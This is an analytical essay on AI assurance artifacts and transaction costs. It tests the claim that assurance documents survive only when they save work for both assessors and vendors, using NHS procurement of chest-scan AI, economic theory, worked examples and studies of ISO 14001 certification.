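# Do AI assurance documents and tests survive only when they save work for both sides?

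## What assurance artifacts are and what the cost claim says

AI assurance means finding out whether an AI system is safe, secure and fit for its job, and showing the result to people who did not build it, mostly buyers, regulators and outside reviewers. Few of them can examine the system directly, so they rely on documents and test results such as questionnaires that vendors fill in, auditors' reports, benchmark scores and written safety arguments. Some of these become routine, and others disappear after a few uses. One explanation is that the ones that last save work for both the party doing the checking and the party being checked.

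### One purchase: chest-scan software in the NHS

In 2023 NHS England, which leads England's public health service, put £21 million into AI software for detecting lung cancer and other disease on chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 NHS Trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks as they bought the software.

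A supplier first had to get onto a national procurement framework, a list of approved sellers. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the same programme, reports that suppliers had to file evidence on cybersecurity, compliance with the medical devices regulator, price and capacity to deploy at many sites. Approved suppliers could then bid to whichever networks they chose. Each network wrote a specification, with help from a national template, and received between four and nine tenders.

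Panels of radiologists, radiographers, IT staff and managers scored the tenders, first individually and then as a group. Quality carried 40 to 80% of the marks and price 20 to 50%. Several panel members found the tenders hard to read because suppliers had attached a lot of supporting material, some of it very technical. Some members doubted that they could tell one AI tender from another. To make this easier, a few networks had each member score only the criteria in their own field. Sixteen suppliers bid across the ten networks, and two of them won every contract the networks had awarded.

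Losing bidders asked for feedback, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. NHS England had expected signed contracts by November 2023, but the three networks the researchers watched most closely signed in March, May and September 2024.

Staff then had to repeat much of the checking Trust by Trust, because each Trust had its own procedures and templates for approving patient safety and data protection, and many were unwilling or unable to process a form in any other layout. Suppliers' staff sat in on the planning meetings and helped write documents. Where a Trust had a dedicated project manager, the manager chased the signatures. Elsewhere, hospital staff did it on top of their daily work. In one Trust, the clinical safety officer went through the hazard documents during an extended project meeting, which brought approval sooner. NHS England had planned for the software to go live from December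 2023. It was running in 24 of the 66 Trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

Neither study reports how many hours the work took, which makes a claim about cost hard to test. Some of the delay also had nothing to do with assurance, since hospitals were busy with winter and engineers had to connect the software to a different imaging system in nearly every Trust. But a single framework approval let a supplier bid to any network, while a Trust's safety form was valid only for that Trust.

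### The terms

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) separates assurance from audit, a distinction borrowed from business accounting. In the paper's usage, an audit examines what a system does, usually after release, and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also covers how people built and run the system, continues throughout its life, and aims at improvement. An audit can be part of assurance.

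An assurance artifact is a document or test result that someone makes to give someone else grounds to trust a system or its maker. The assessor is the party that must decide whether to trust them. In the NHS purchase, the assessors were first the framework's administrators, then a network's panel, then a Trust's safety and data protection staff. The assessed party is the vendor or developer whose system or practices are being judged.

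Four kinds of artifact matter most for AI. A questionnaire is a list of questions from an assessor, or from a body acting for many assessors. The vendor answers in writing, usually without outside verification. An attestation report is an independent accountant's written opinion on a company's controls. The best known is the SOC 2 report, which covers matters such as data security, and a vendor can give it to any number of customers. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests, with scoring code, that anyone with access can run on many AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It can draw on the other three, and it is the only one that must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion.

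A transaction cost is the cost of making and policing a deal, not the cost of the thing traded. Economists commonly divide transaction costs by activity, and the NHS purchase involved all the usual ones. Search is finding out who sells chest-scan software. Measurement is working out how good each product is, which here meant scoring tenders and, later, running the chosen tool on old scans. Bargaining covers the contracts and the disputes with losing bidders. Monitoring covers the performance data that every Trust had to supply before and after go-live. An assurance artifact can reduce only these transaction costs. Connecting the software to a hospital's image archive is not one of them, because a buyer who trusted the vendor completely would still have to do it.

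That part is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on any invoice. *Paying for clinical AI* advises health systems to budget for validation, monitoring and oversight as well as the vendor's charges. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) trace much of the problem to the gap between what sellers and buyers know, and argue that audits, procurement standards and investors' due diligence can narrow it.

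Assurance is also an industry. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put the UK market at 524 firms, about 12,600 staff and £1.01 billion of gross value added (output minus bought-in inputs). Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance. The largest group, 225, are AI developers, so many sellers of assurance could also be subject to it. The forecasts are less certain than the count. The 2024 report projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the forecast to £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption come down. It also gives a figure of 161 UK-based assurance firms without reconciling it with the 524. The roadmap calls the quality of the services on sale unclear, and it found no AI assurance certification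 from a body accredited by the national accreditation service. The government's remedies so far are an £11 million innovation fund, which the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists as active, and a consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to build an assurance profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names a code of ethics and a skills framework among the consortium's first tasks.

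### The claim as an argument

The claim about cost and survival has four steps.

1. Using an assurance artifact costs each side something in every cycle, whether the cycle is a purchase, a contract renewal or a new version of the system.
2. Either side can drop the artifact or replace it.
3. Each side keeps it only if it costs less than that side's best alternative.
4. So the artifacts that survive are those that cut costs for both sides.

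Survival here means continued use in real decisions over several cycles. A form that is still posted on a website but that no buyer opens has not survived.

Assurance documents take work from both the manufacturer and the buyer. One example is NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, a standard form for digital health products. The manufacturer must keep a completed form up to date for every version of the product. The buyer needs competent people to review five areas, from clinical safety to accessibility.

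The second step holds only in some cases. A Trust uses this freedom when it refuses to process a form in another Trust's layout. A supplier has less of it, because it cannot sell a medical device in Britain without satisfying the regulator. Wherever a law or a dominant buyer requires an artifact, the assessed party can drop it only by leaving the market.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, which depends on what counts as a cost. The claim is testable only if "cost" is limited to the hours and fees that go into making the artifact, checking it, arguing over it and keeping it current. If the word covered everything a party would rather avoid, including lost sales, fines and embarrassment, then whatever people kept using must have been worth it to them, and no observation could count against the claim. "Best alternative" must also be defined narrowly, as another way of settling the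 same question about trust, such as a buyer's own questionnaire or a direct trial.

A buyer's own trial gives some idea of how much work an assurance document could replace. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes how McLeod Health, a US health system, looked for software that drafts clinical notes from conversations with patients. Its staff began a market scan in February 2024, put four vendors through a live patient simulation, and started a 90-day pilot that October. An artifact that replaced even part of this process could take a lot of work and still save work overall.

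Under the narrow meaning, the third step is no longer obviously true, because a vendor may willingly spend more hours on a document that wins customers. The argument also doesn't strictly show that an artifact must save work for both sides. If a buyer saves a hundred hours and the vendor loses twenty, the vendor can raise its price to cover the twenty, and the artifact may last although it saves work only for the buyer. The claim requires such compensation to be rare or difficult, which is plausible for a free public questionnaire but much less so for a large contract.

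### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that assurance survives because it saves work could mean any of three things, and different evidence would refute each.

The claim may mean that an artifact lasts only if it saves work for both sides. An artifact that stayed in regular use for several cycles, while one side spent more on it than a workable alternative would have required, would refute this. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, might be a counterexample. DSIT's roadmap cites a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the expense. Those departures fit the claim, but the firms that stayed would count against it if they had a cheaper way to satisfy the same customers.

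Or they may mean that saving work is sufficient, so that any artifact which does it for both sides will last. An artifact that demonstrably saved both sides work and still fell out of use would refute this. Such cases are hard to find because abandoned forms leave few records. The NHS Trusts provide a close example. A common approval form looked like an obvious way to save work for suppliers and for the networks, but the Trusts did not adopt one. A defender could reply that each Trust's own governance staff would have had to learn a new form and would have gained little, so the form would not have saved work for both sides. Better evidence may come from the DTAC form. In February 2026 NHS England cut the form's questions by a quarter, with the stated aim of making assurance less demanding for both industry and the NHS, and told buyers to stop writing their own versions. If Trusts keep using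 their own forms even though the standard one takes less work for them and for suppliers, that would count against the claim that saving work is sufficient.

The last reading is that saving work is the main cause of survival, ahead of legal compulsion, habit and the interests of those who sell certificates. It allows exceptions in both directions, so one case cannot refute it. It would count against this reading if artifacts that save little work generally lasted as long as those that save a lot when the law treated both alike, or if an artifact's use barely changed when the work it requires doubled. This is probably the version most people have in mind. It is also the hardest to test, because a mandatory form that also saves work could have survived for either reason.

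### The worry about cheap artifacts

The four steps don't cover how well the artifact distinguishes a sound system from a poor one. The features that make it low-effort and reusable may also let every system pass.

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has an AI FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for vendors. A vendor can fill it in once, and agencies can look it up in a public registry. More than 300 public bodies have used it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed sheets and found that 21 reported no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a performance measure but gave no number for it. None of the scores that vendors did report came from a publicly available dataset, so buyers had little basis for comparing them. The coalition reviews sheets mainly for completeness.

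A vendor with a weak product can write "high accuracy" in an open text box as easily as a vendor with a strong one. Vendors give even less detail when their answers will be reused, because they expect competitors to read them. Agencies then fall back on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, which cover how a company runs itself but don't show whether its model is biased or suits the task.

An assurance process can save work and still be sound. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* describes a health system where a data scientist asks a short set of questions about each proposed AI product and orders a full review only if the answers show a need for one. Staff have classed about half of the products as low-risk. This saves a lot of work, and is justified if those products really are low-risk.

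The important property in both cases is discriminating power, meaning how much more often good systems pass than bad ones. When an artifact passes a bad system, the harm comes later than the hours saved, and much of it falls on a patient or resident who had no part in the purchase. Buyer and vendor can therefore both save work with an artifact that has no discriminating power, which gives both a reason to keep it.

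## How a shared artifact saves work for both sides

A shared artifact saves work only if it replaces effort that buyers and vendors would otherwise repeat in every deal. Economists have studied this kind of repeated effort since the 1930s, mostly to explain why firms exist, and their reasoning applies fairly directly to assurance.

### Why deals cost something

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist, even though markets already coordinate production, because using a market has a cost. A buyer must find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow directions within limits. The firm stops growing when arranging one more transaction internally would cost as much as making it on the market.

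Coase also mentioned ways to reduce the costs of using a market without forming a firm. Specialists can sell information about prices, and some markets, such as produce exchanges, have techniques for keeping contract costs low, but neither removes the costs entirely. A shared assurance artifact similarly reduces work without eliminating it, since someone still has to send it and someone has to read it.

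Some deals cost far more to arrange than others. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, attributed the difference to uncertainty, how often the deal recurs, and above all how much the parties invest in things that are useful only to each other. A supplier that builds special equipment for one buyer can't easily sell the output elsewhere, and the buyer can't easily find another source on good terms. Each can then press the other for better terms. Training and experience can also be investments of this kind. If only one hospital accepts a particular safety form, a vendor's staff who learn how to fill it in have made a small investment in that hospital. If hospitals share a common form, the staff can reuse what they learned.

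Williamson points out that special arrangements have set-up costs, which the parties recover more easily when transactions recur. A standard questionnaire is therefore hardly worth writing for a product that only three customers will ever buy. Long relationships can also make a standard form less useful, because people who deal with each other repeatedly develop a shorthand and some trust. A buyer renewing a contract with a vendor it has used for ten years may learn more from a phone call than from the form.

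### Measuring once

The closest match to the assurance problem is an argument in Barzel's *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (1982) about shoppers who want oranges for juice but can't see how much each one holds. If the oranges in a bin all have the same price but vary a lot in juice, shoppers pick through them. A shopper who will accept only the top quarter has to inspect about four oranges for each one bought, and the next shopper inspects some of the same oranges again.

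The seller can prevent this by sorting the oranges into classes, just finely enough that picking through a class isn't worth a shopper's time. The seller then measures each orange only once, whereas shoppers would measure every orange at least once and some repeatedly. If measuring takes the seller no more effort than it takes a buyer, competition pushes sellers to do it, because shoppers consider their own effort as well as the price.

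A shared artifact works best when all buyers want the same thing. Most goods have many attributes, and Barzel expected buyers to keep picking by those that the seller had ignored. Maloney's (2004) lecture notes on Barzel's article, from an economics course at Clemson University, explain that having several buyers sort the same goods is wasteful if they care about the same qualities but efficient if they care about different ones. Every hospital can use the same answer about whether a vendor encrypts stored data, but one hospital's test of the vendor's model may not settle whether it works on another hospital's patients.

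*Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating AI in healthcare, gives the example of a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic, a health records company. An outside validation found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. (AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) A hospital that relied on the original evaluation would have avoided running its own test, but the tool would have been much weaker than it expected.

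Sellers who do the measuring can also cheat. Barzel noted that if buyers test only the end of a rope, the maker can strengthen just the end. The problem is worse in a chain of producers, where each firm needs to know about the work done in earlier steps. A firm could pass its own assessment down the chain, but it gains from overstating, so the next firm has to verify the figures. A separate organisation that checks every step avoids this repetition. Barzel suggested that this is one purpose of a firm. An outside auditor can do a similar job for companies that stay separate.

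Shared assurance may also affect whether an organisation makes something or buys it. Blair, Williams and Lin (2008), in *The Roles of Standardization, Certification and Assurance Services in Global Commerce*, studied food and clothing supply chains, where the use of outside inspectors had grown quickly. They argue that a company can outsource production at lower cost once inspectors can check suppliers against an industry standard, and that this may have been an important factor in two decades of outsourcing. Barzel (2004), in *Standards and the Form of Agreement*, similarly predicts that new standards reduce vertical integration, meaning the ownership of several stages of production by one company, because they make it clearer what the parties are exchanging. A hospital or city faces a similar choice when it decides whether to build an AI system or buy one. If the argument holds there too,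 good shared assurance should make buying easier, particularly for organisations that couldn't examine a vendor's system themselves.

An outside checker is cheaper only under some conditions. According to *The Certification Paradox* (2019), certifiers reduce the cost of trade by lending their reputation and expertise to sellers who can't make credible promises, or to buyers who can't judge quality at a comparable cost. In its work on food labels, the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service says one body testing for many firms may be cheaper than each firm or consumer testing alone if the average cost per test falls as volume rises.

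### The arithmetic

Suppose that each of n vendors deals with each of m buyers, and that every buyer runs its own assessment of every vendor. Each assessment takes the vendor a hours and the buyer b hours. The total is

nm(a + b).

Now suppose that each vendor produces one artifact that every buyer accepts. Producing it takes F hours. Sending it to a buyer takes the vendor s hours, and reading it takes the buyer g hours. The total becomes

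nF + nm(s + g).

Dividing this total by the number of assessments, nm, gives an average of F/m + s + g hours each, compared with a + b before. The average depends on m, the number of buyers over which a vendor can spread the work of producing the artifact, but not on n, the number of vendors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 buyers each assess the same 25 vendors. Each separate assessment takes the vendor 20 hours and the buyer 10, so together they take 25 × 40 × 30 = 30,000 hours. A shared artifact takes each vendor 60 hours to produce and one hour to send to each buyer, who spends four hours reading it. Producing the artifacts takes 25 × 60 = 1,500 hours, and sending and reading them takes 25 × 40 × 5 = 5,000, for a total of 6,500 hours.

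A vendor saves time only if it has at least four buyers. With three, it spends 63 hours on the shared artifact, compared with 60 on separate assessments, but with four it spends 64 instead of 80. A buyer saves time from the first vendor, because four hours of reading replace ten hours of work.

In practice buyers rarely rely on the shared document alone. They may ask about their own data or patients, and they will ask some questions again because their lawyers prefer their own wording. If half of the old work returns, it adds 15,000 hours, which raises the shared total to 21,500 and cuts the saving from 78% to 28%. A vendor then needs seven buyers before it gains anything, and a buyer saves only one hour per assessment.

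At these numbers, buyers are worse off once more than 60% of the old work returns, while vendors with 40 buyers still gain until the share reaches 87.5%. Between those two shares, the two sides can disagree about whether the artifact saves work and both be right, because it saves work for vendors but adds work for buyers.

Assuming that every buyer assesses every vendor also tends to overstate the savings. In the NHS purchase of chest-scan software, suppliers submitted an estimated 2.5 to 5.6 bids each on average, which is close to the break-even point in the example. The winners then dealt with far more Trusts than that, so a common safety form could have saved more work at that stage.

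Frequent updates also reduce the saving. If a vendor with 40 buyers had to redo the full 60 hours of work for each of twelve monthly releases, it would spend 760 hours a year, including sending one copy to each buyer, compared with 800 hours for 40 separate assessments. In practice, an update should take much less time than a new document, but only if the vendor can tell which answers the new release has changed.

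### Who saves and who pays

One side can end up with more work even when the total saving is large. The table uses the same 25 vendors and 40 buyers, again with invented hours.

| Arrangement | Vendors' hours | Buyers' hours | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate assessments | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Shared artifact | 2,500 | 4,000 | 6,500 |
| Shared artifact, with half the old work returning | 12,500 | 9,000 | 21,500 |
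| Vague artifact: 20 hours to produce, 12 to read | 1,500 | 12,000 | 13,500 |
| Very long artifact: 900 hours to produce, 4 to read | 23,500 | 4,000 | 27,500 |

In the fourth row, vendors write short, vague answers that buyers have to interpret. Total hours are less than half those for separate assessments, yet buyers spend 2,000 hours more than before. Something like this may be happening with the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who write, review or use the sheets. Vendors often saw them as marketing or a low-risk obligation, while governments wanted them for due diligence and risk assessment. The coalition leaves each government to interpret the answers, and governments vary widely in their ability to do so. Some of the work has clearly moved to them, but the study doesn't count hours, so it can't show whether they spend more time than they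 would if they asked vendors their own questions.

In the last row, buyers agree on a form so long that each vendor needs 900 hours to complete it, 140 more than answering the buyers separately would take. Total hours across buyers and vendors still fall, so evidence that a standard saves work overall is not enough to support the claim, which requires a saving on each side.

Vendors don't all gain equally either. In the basic example, the shared artifact takes 2.5 hours per customer for a vendor with 40 customers and 31 hours per customer for a newcomer with two. Large vendors may favor a demanding standard for this reason. The USDA Economic Research Service warns that well-established producers can use standards as a barrier to entry.

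The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write the common standard's questions, get buyers to agree on them and revise them as the technology changes. Suppose this takes 2,000 hours. The basic example saves 23,500 hours in total, so the standard is still well worth having. But each vendor saves only 700 hours and each buyer only 150, so none of them would write it alone.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about the infrastructure for testing AI models, calling it a public good that everyone needs but no single organisation has enough incentive to build. The project provides a common format for test results and a public repository that volunteers help to fill. About 150 researchers gave feedback on the design, and significant contributors can become co-authors. Reformatting old logs by hand is a large barrier to adoption, so the project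 also supplies programs that convert existing results automatically. This keeps F small for people who have already run the tests.

Co-authorship suits academics as a reward, but a city's purchasing office would need another reason to contribute. The GovAI Coalition addresses this by acting as a club of buyers. In *The Transaction Costs Perspective on Standards as a Source of Trade*, den Butter, Groot and Lazrak (2007) discuss both clubs and governments as providers of standards. Their main example is the shipping container, which greatly reduced transport costs. They also note that users of a worldwide standard can get locked in once they have invested heavily in it. A standard could then stay in use after a cheaper one became available because nobody wants to pay to switch.

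### What is known about duplicated work

NHS hospitals repeated safety and data protection checks Trust by Trust, which is one of the clearest documented cases of duplication in AI assurance. Less detailed evidence from elsewhere also suggests duplication.

Fathom's *The Missing Layer* draws on conversations with leaders in healthcare, finance, real estate and AI assurance. The organisations deploying AI were building their assurance frameworks largely from scratch, and the essay calls the resulting expense a "fragmentation tax". Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai Health System in New York, said using external auditors for every application would be unworkable, although it becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions. The essay argues for shared infrastructure and gives no hours or prices, so it is better evidence that deployers find the duplication a burden than of the burden's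 size.

Testing AI models involves a different kind of duplicated work, because people often can't reuse existing results. Batzner and colleagues' repository covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results in 31 formats. Even two scores with the same label may not be comparable. Evaluators reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, because they used different evaluation software. A researcher who finds both scores without that context has to investigate the difference or rerun the test. Preparing the data for a large comparison can take weeks.

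Outside assessments of the most advanced models have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many evaluations depend on private prompts, specialised human expertise or particular software settings that the evaluators don't fully document or share. Public reports often omit details that a second assessor would need to verify the result. Assessors also work under severe time pressure, rarely with more than a few weeks to finish, which probably makes it harder to write up the method for others. A report may therefore be useful to whoever commissioned it but save the next assessor very little work.

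*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a survey of US health systems, describes proposals from the Coalition for Health AI and others for networks that would divide up the work of evaluation and share the findings. Journals and conferences may be too slow for sharing findings and tend to favour positive results.

However, some repeated work isn't duplication, and some of the work that a shared artifact is supposed to replace was never being done. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, of which only 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% assessed bias. If a hospital did no evaluation before, reading a shared one adds to its work.

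This can change whether the shared artifact saves work. If the buyers in the example had been running only a fifth of the possible assessments, the separate approach would have taken 6,000 hours. Producing the shared artifact and having every buyer read every vendor's copy takes 6,500. The extra 500 hours would probably be worthwhile, since each buyer would know something about all 25 vendors, but the benefit would be more assurance rather than less work.

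### Whether cost is the right thing to count

Vendors have reasons other than saving time to produce assurance artifacts. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* attributes demand for independent assurance to regulation, liability and market expectations. Kuehnert and colleagues found that completing an AI FactSheet had become an initial requirement for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its member agencies. A vendor with two government customers might spend 62 hours on such a document instead of 40 hours on separate answers, and consider the extra 22 hours worthwhile if the document brought in a third customer.

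This case fits the cost claim only if keeping the sale counts as a saving for the vendor. That uses the broad meaning of cost again, under which the claim can't be false.

Transaction-cost theory has faced this objection for decades. Williamson's 1979 article quotes the economist Stanley Fischer's suspicion that "almost anything can be rationalized" by choosing suitable transaction costs. In *The Logic of Economic Organization*, Williamson (1988) conceded that the theory had begun as a tautology and had made little progress for 35 years because nobody had made it measurable. The remedy was to identify features of a transaction that an observer can check and use them to predict how people will organise it.

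In one of Williamson's examples, railways carried car parts in extra-large wagons fitted with racks. At first the railways owned both. The wagons could serve any car maker, but each set of racks was useful to only one, so the racks were riskier for a railway to own. Disputes arose over the racks, most of which the shippers came to own. An observer could have predicted this from the equipment alone.

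The method is less convincing when someone supplies the measurement after the fact. Coase doubted that specialised investments explained much, evidently because the company A. O. Smith had supplied car makers with body frames under ordinary contracts, without a merger. Williamson replied that frames probably required less specialised investment than the body panels that General Motors had brought in-house. That may be true, but it was a conjecture, and if any counterexample can be answered with a conjecture, Fischer's criticism of the theory still applies.

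The cost of an assurance artifact is best defined narrowly, as the hours and fees spent per decision. A decision is one assessor's choice about one system, whether at purchase, at renewal or when a new version arrives. The vendor's cost is its share of producing and updating the artifact, plus the time spent sending it and answering follow-up questions, plus any auditor's fee. The buyer's cost is the time spent reading and following up, plus any fee of its own. Hours that a vendor recovers through a higher price still count as the vendor's, and who bears the cost in the end is a separate question. This definition excludes the harm done by a bad system that passes, which needs to be accounted for separately.

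An observer can find out how many buyers accept an artifact, and how much custom work remains afterward, before knowing whether the artifact will last. If artifacts survive only by saving work, an artifact should disappear when few buyers accept it or when buyers still ask most of their old questions. If vendors keep producing it anyway because it wins them sales, it has survived for a reason other than saved work.

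## What counts as survival, and what else could explain it

People who say an assurance artifact has survived may mean that someone still issues it, that assessors still ask for it, or that it still affects assessors' decisions. Most of the available evidence is about the first two, but the claim that artifacts survive only when they save work for both sides is about the third.

### Issued, demanded and used

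Issuing is the easiest sign of survival to count. In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) report that more than 600,000 companies worldwide had certificates for management standards, which cover matters such as quality, safety and pollution control. Such a count includes any certificate that a company renews out of habit and no customer opens.

Demand for a document in tenders and contracts is better evidence than a count of certificates, but a buyer may require the document only because the requirement came with a template. If every bidder already has the document, it will not affect which vendor the buyer chooses.

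An artifact changes a decision if the assessor would otherwise have acted differently, for example by accepting a vendor it rejected or running a check that the artifact made unnecessary. Skipped checks matter most for the claim about saving work, because they are where the assessor saves it. Counting rejections can be misleading, because weak vendors who expect to fail may never apply. An artifact that every applicant passes could therefore still be keeping weak vendors out. Dropping the requirement and seeing who applies would test this.

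A standard can also change decisions without improving them. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, describes two ways a standard can fail. Companies may adopt it on paper and ignore it in practice, or they may follow every rule without achieving its purpose. The second failure is common where outsiders can't easily measure results or trace their causes. Wijen argues that the usual remedy for the first failure makes the second worse, because strict, uniform rules are easy to enforce but suit few of the companies that have to follow them. Buyers could rely on such a standard for decades, and skip a good deal of checking, without getting better suppliers.

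An artifact can also disappear after succeeding. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency ran 33/50, a voluntary programme in which companies publicly reported their progress in reducing emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. Matus (2010), in *Standardization, Certification, and Labeling*, reports that participants cut emissions more than other companies did, and that the agency reached its goal of a 50% reduction a year before the 1995 deadline. The programme later closed, so counting only surviving schemes as successes would class it as a failure.

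### Four rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is law. If a document or test survives because the law requires it, companies just outside the law's scope should mostly not use it, use should rise and fall with enforcement, and repeal should end it even if it takes no more work than before. If it survives because it saves companies work, they should keep using it after repeal, and some should have adopted it without being required to.

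Protection from blame is harder to observe. An official who buys a system that later fails can point to the certificate in the file. If this is why artifacts last, we would expect assessors to collect documents that they don't read, ask for more of them after a public failure, and prefer a famous certificate to an unfamiliar one that is cheaper and more informative. An artifact could then last indefinitely without changing any decisions. Fear of blame can also make an artifact less likely to survive, since a company may avoid a cheap test if a plaintiff could use the result in court.

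A third explanation is imitation. Many sociologists of organisations think that companies gain legitimacy by doing what others in their field do, whether or not it helps them. If so, a company will adopt an artifact because its peers have it, even when its own customers never ask for it. Clusters of adopters are weak evidence for imitation, though. A shared artifact saves more work when more buyers accept it, so companies trying to save work would also form clusters.

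Delmas and Toffel (2008), in *Organizational Responses to Environmental Demands*, offer a sharper test with a study of nearly 500 US industrial plants, which could certify to an international environmental standard, join voluntary government programmes, or do both. Marketing departments hear mostly from customers and legal departments mostly from regulators, so Delmas and Toffel expected a plant's choice to depend partly on which department had more influence at headquarters, and their results supported this. The cost claim does not explain why a stronger legal department at one company would lead its plant to choose differently from another plant with the same customers and expenses.

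The last rival explanation is pressure from a powerful customer. It predicts a sharp difference between that customer's suppliers and otherwise similar companies, and that suppliers will comply even if the artifact creates more work for them than it saves. The customer may well save work, so this explanation differs from the claim that both sides must save work only in whether the supplier has to.

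### Why factories certified to ISO 14001

King and colleagues' study of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, provides the most useful evidence for separating these explanations. To be certified, a plant must have an environmental management system, which means written objectives, training, assigned responsibilities and internal audits. An outside auditor checks that the system exists. The standard doesn't limit how much the plant may pollute.

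The study covered 7,899 US manufacturing plants from 1995 to 2001, with certification records running to 2002. About 7% eventually certified. King and colleagues expected plants to certify when buyers found them hard to check or had more reason to worry about being cheated. They had no data on individual sales, so they used the distance from each plant to the nearest member of the industry that bought most of its kind of product. They also measured how much of the plant's industry sold abroad, whether the plant's parent company owned a likely buyer, and how common such ties were across the industry.

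Their main model was a probit, which adds up a plant's characteristics into a score and converts the score into a probability:

P(plant *i* certifies in the year after *t*) = F(a*ᵢ* + bX*ᵢₜ*)

X*ᵢₜ* is the list of characteristics in year *t*, b is the list of their weights, a*ᵢ* is a term for unmeasured differences between plants, and F is the cumulative normal curve. A positive weight means the characteristic makes certification more likely.

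A plain probit can mislead, because something unmeasured, such as a company's culture, might lead a plant both to set up a management system and to certify it. King and colleagues therefore also estimated two linked equations on 1995 data. The first predicted which plants had a system, and the second predicted which of the 3,300 plants with one would certify it. The estimated weights were as follows.

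| Characteristic of the plant | Certified, yearly data | Certified, 1995 data | Had a management system | Certified, among plants with a system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to nearest likely buyer (log of miles) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01† | 0.07 |
| Industry's sales abroad | 0.06† | 0.12 | 0.06† | 0.21 |
| Parent company owns a likely buyer | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.03† | 0.26 |
| Supplier–buyer ties common in the industry | 0.21 | 0.34 | −0.14 | 0.34 |
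| Environmental performance | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Supplies car makers | 0.43 | 0.85 | −0.22† | 0.99 |

† Not significant at the 1% level, the threshold the study used.

Distance from buyers made plants more likely to certify but no more likely to have a management system. The same was true of foreign sales, although that result was weaker in the yearly data. If plants had certified because the system helped them run better, distance shouldn't have mattered. Its effect makes sense if plants used the certificate to tell buyers something they would otherwise have had to travel to find out.

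More surprisingly, plants with closer ties to buyers certified more often, although a buyer who knows a supplier well might be expected to need less paperwork. King and colleagues explain that a supplier with a secure customer no longer has competition to keep it careful, so the customer has more need to monitor it. But they measured common ownership, which is a poor guide to how long two independent companies have dealt with each other.

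All this supports the claim about saving work, but the evidence has some large gaps. The study uses distance as a proxy for the buyer's effort in checking a plant, and nobody counted the hours. It has even less evidence on the plants' side, where certifying may have taken more work than answering buyers' questions. Plants also left the main model's sample once they certified, so the study explains why they adopted the certificate but not why they kept it, which is the question for survival.

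### A certificate that dirtier plants were likelier to hold

King and colleagues measured environmental performance by comparing each plant's waste, weighted by toxicity, with the amount expected for a plant of its size and industry. Certified plants performed about 0.18 standard deviations worse than their peers, so a buyer who used certification to find clean suppliers would, on average, have picked slightly dirtier ones.

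This doesn't mean that certification made plants pollute more. Poorly performing plants were more likely to set up a management system, perhaps because they needed it more. Among plants with a system, the poor performers were also more likely to certify, possibly because they were more eager to show customers that they were trying. Having a system was associated with better performance the following year. King and colleagues found no significant improvement from certification itself, but they couldn't rule one out because most plants had held their certificates for only a short time.

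Certified plants were more likely to have a working management system, but they polluted no less than uncertified plants and, if anything, slightly more. Some members of the committee behind the standard had told Congress that it would single out companies committed to environmental excellence. Instead, the certificate gave buyers evidence that a supplier had a management system, which cost less than a visit and may have been all that some of them wanted.

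So an artifact can spread because it saves both sides work, yet fail to do what its designers advertised. Later findings on standards of this kind are mixed. Wijen's literature review cites some studies that found a positive effect on social or environmental results, some that found a modest effect, and some that found no effect or a negative one.

### What the car makers could do

Ford, General Motors and Toyota had all announced that they would give preference to suppliers with certified plants, and their suppliers responded. Under a probit model fitted to the 1995 data, if a plant had a 7% chance of certifying, a tenfold increase in distance to its nearest buyer would raise that chance to about 9%. Supplying car makers would raise it to about 27%.

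Pressure from these customers apparently mattered much more than distance. It also seems to have led to more certificates but not more management systems, since car suppliers were no more likely than other plants to have such a system. This is roughly what the customer-pressure explanation predicts, although it doesn't rule out a saving for the car makers. They could refuse to buy from a supplier but couldn't see how it ran its plant, and a certificate was much cheaper than sending their own inspectors to hundreds of sites.

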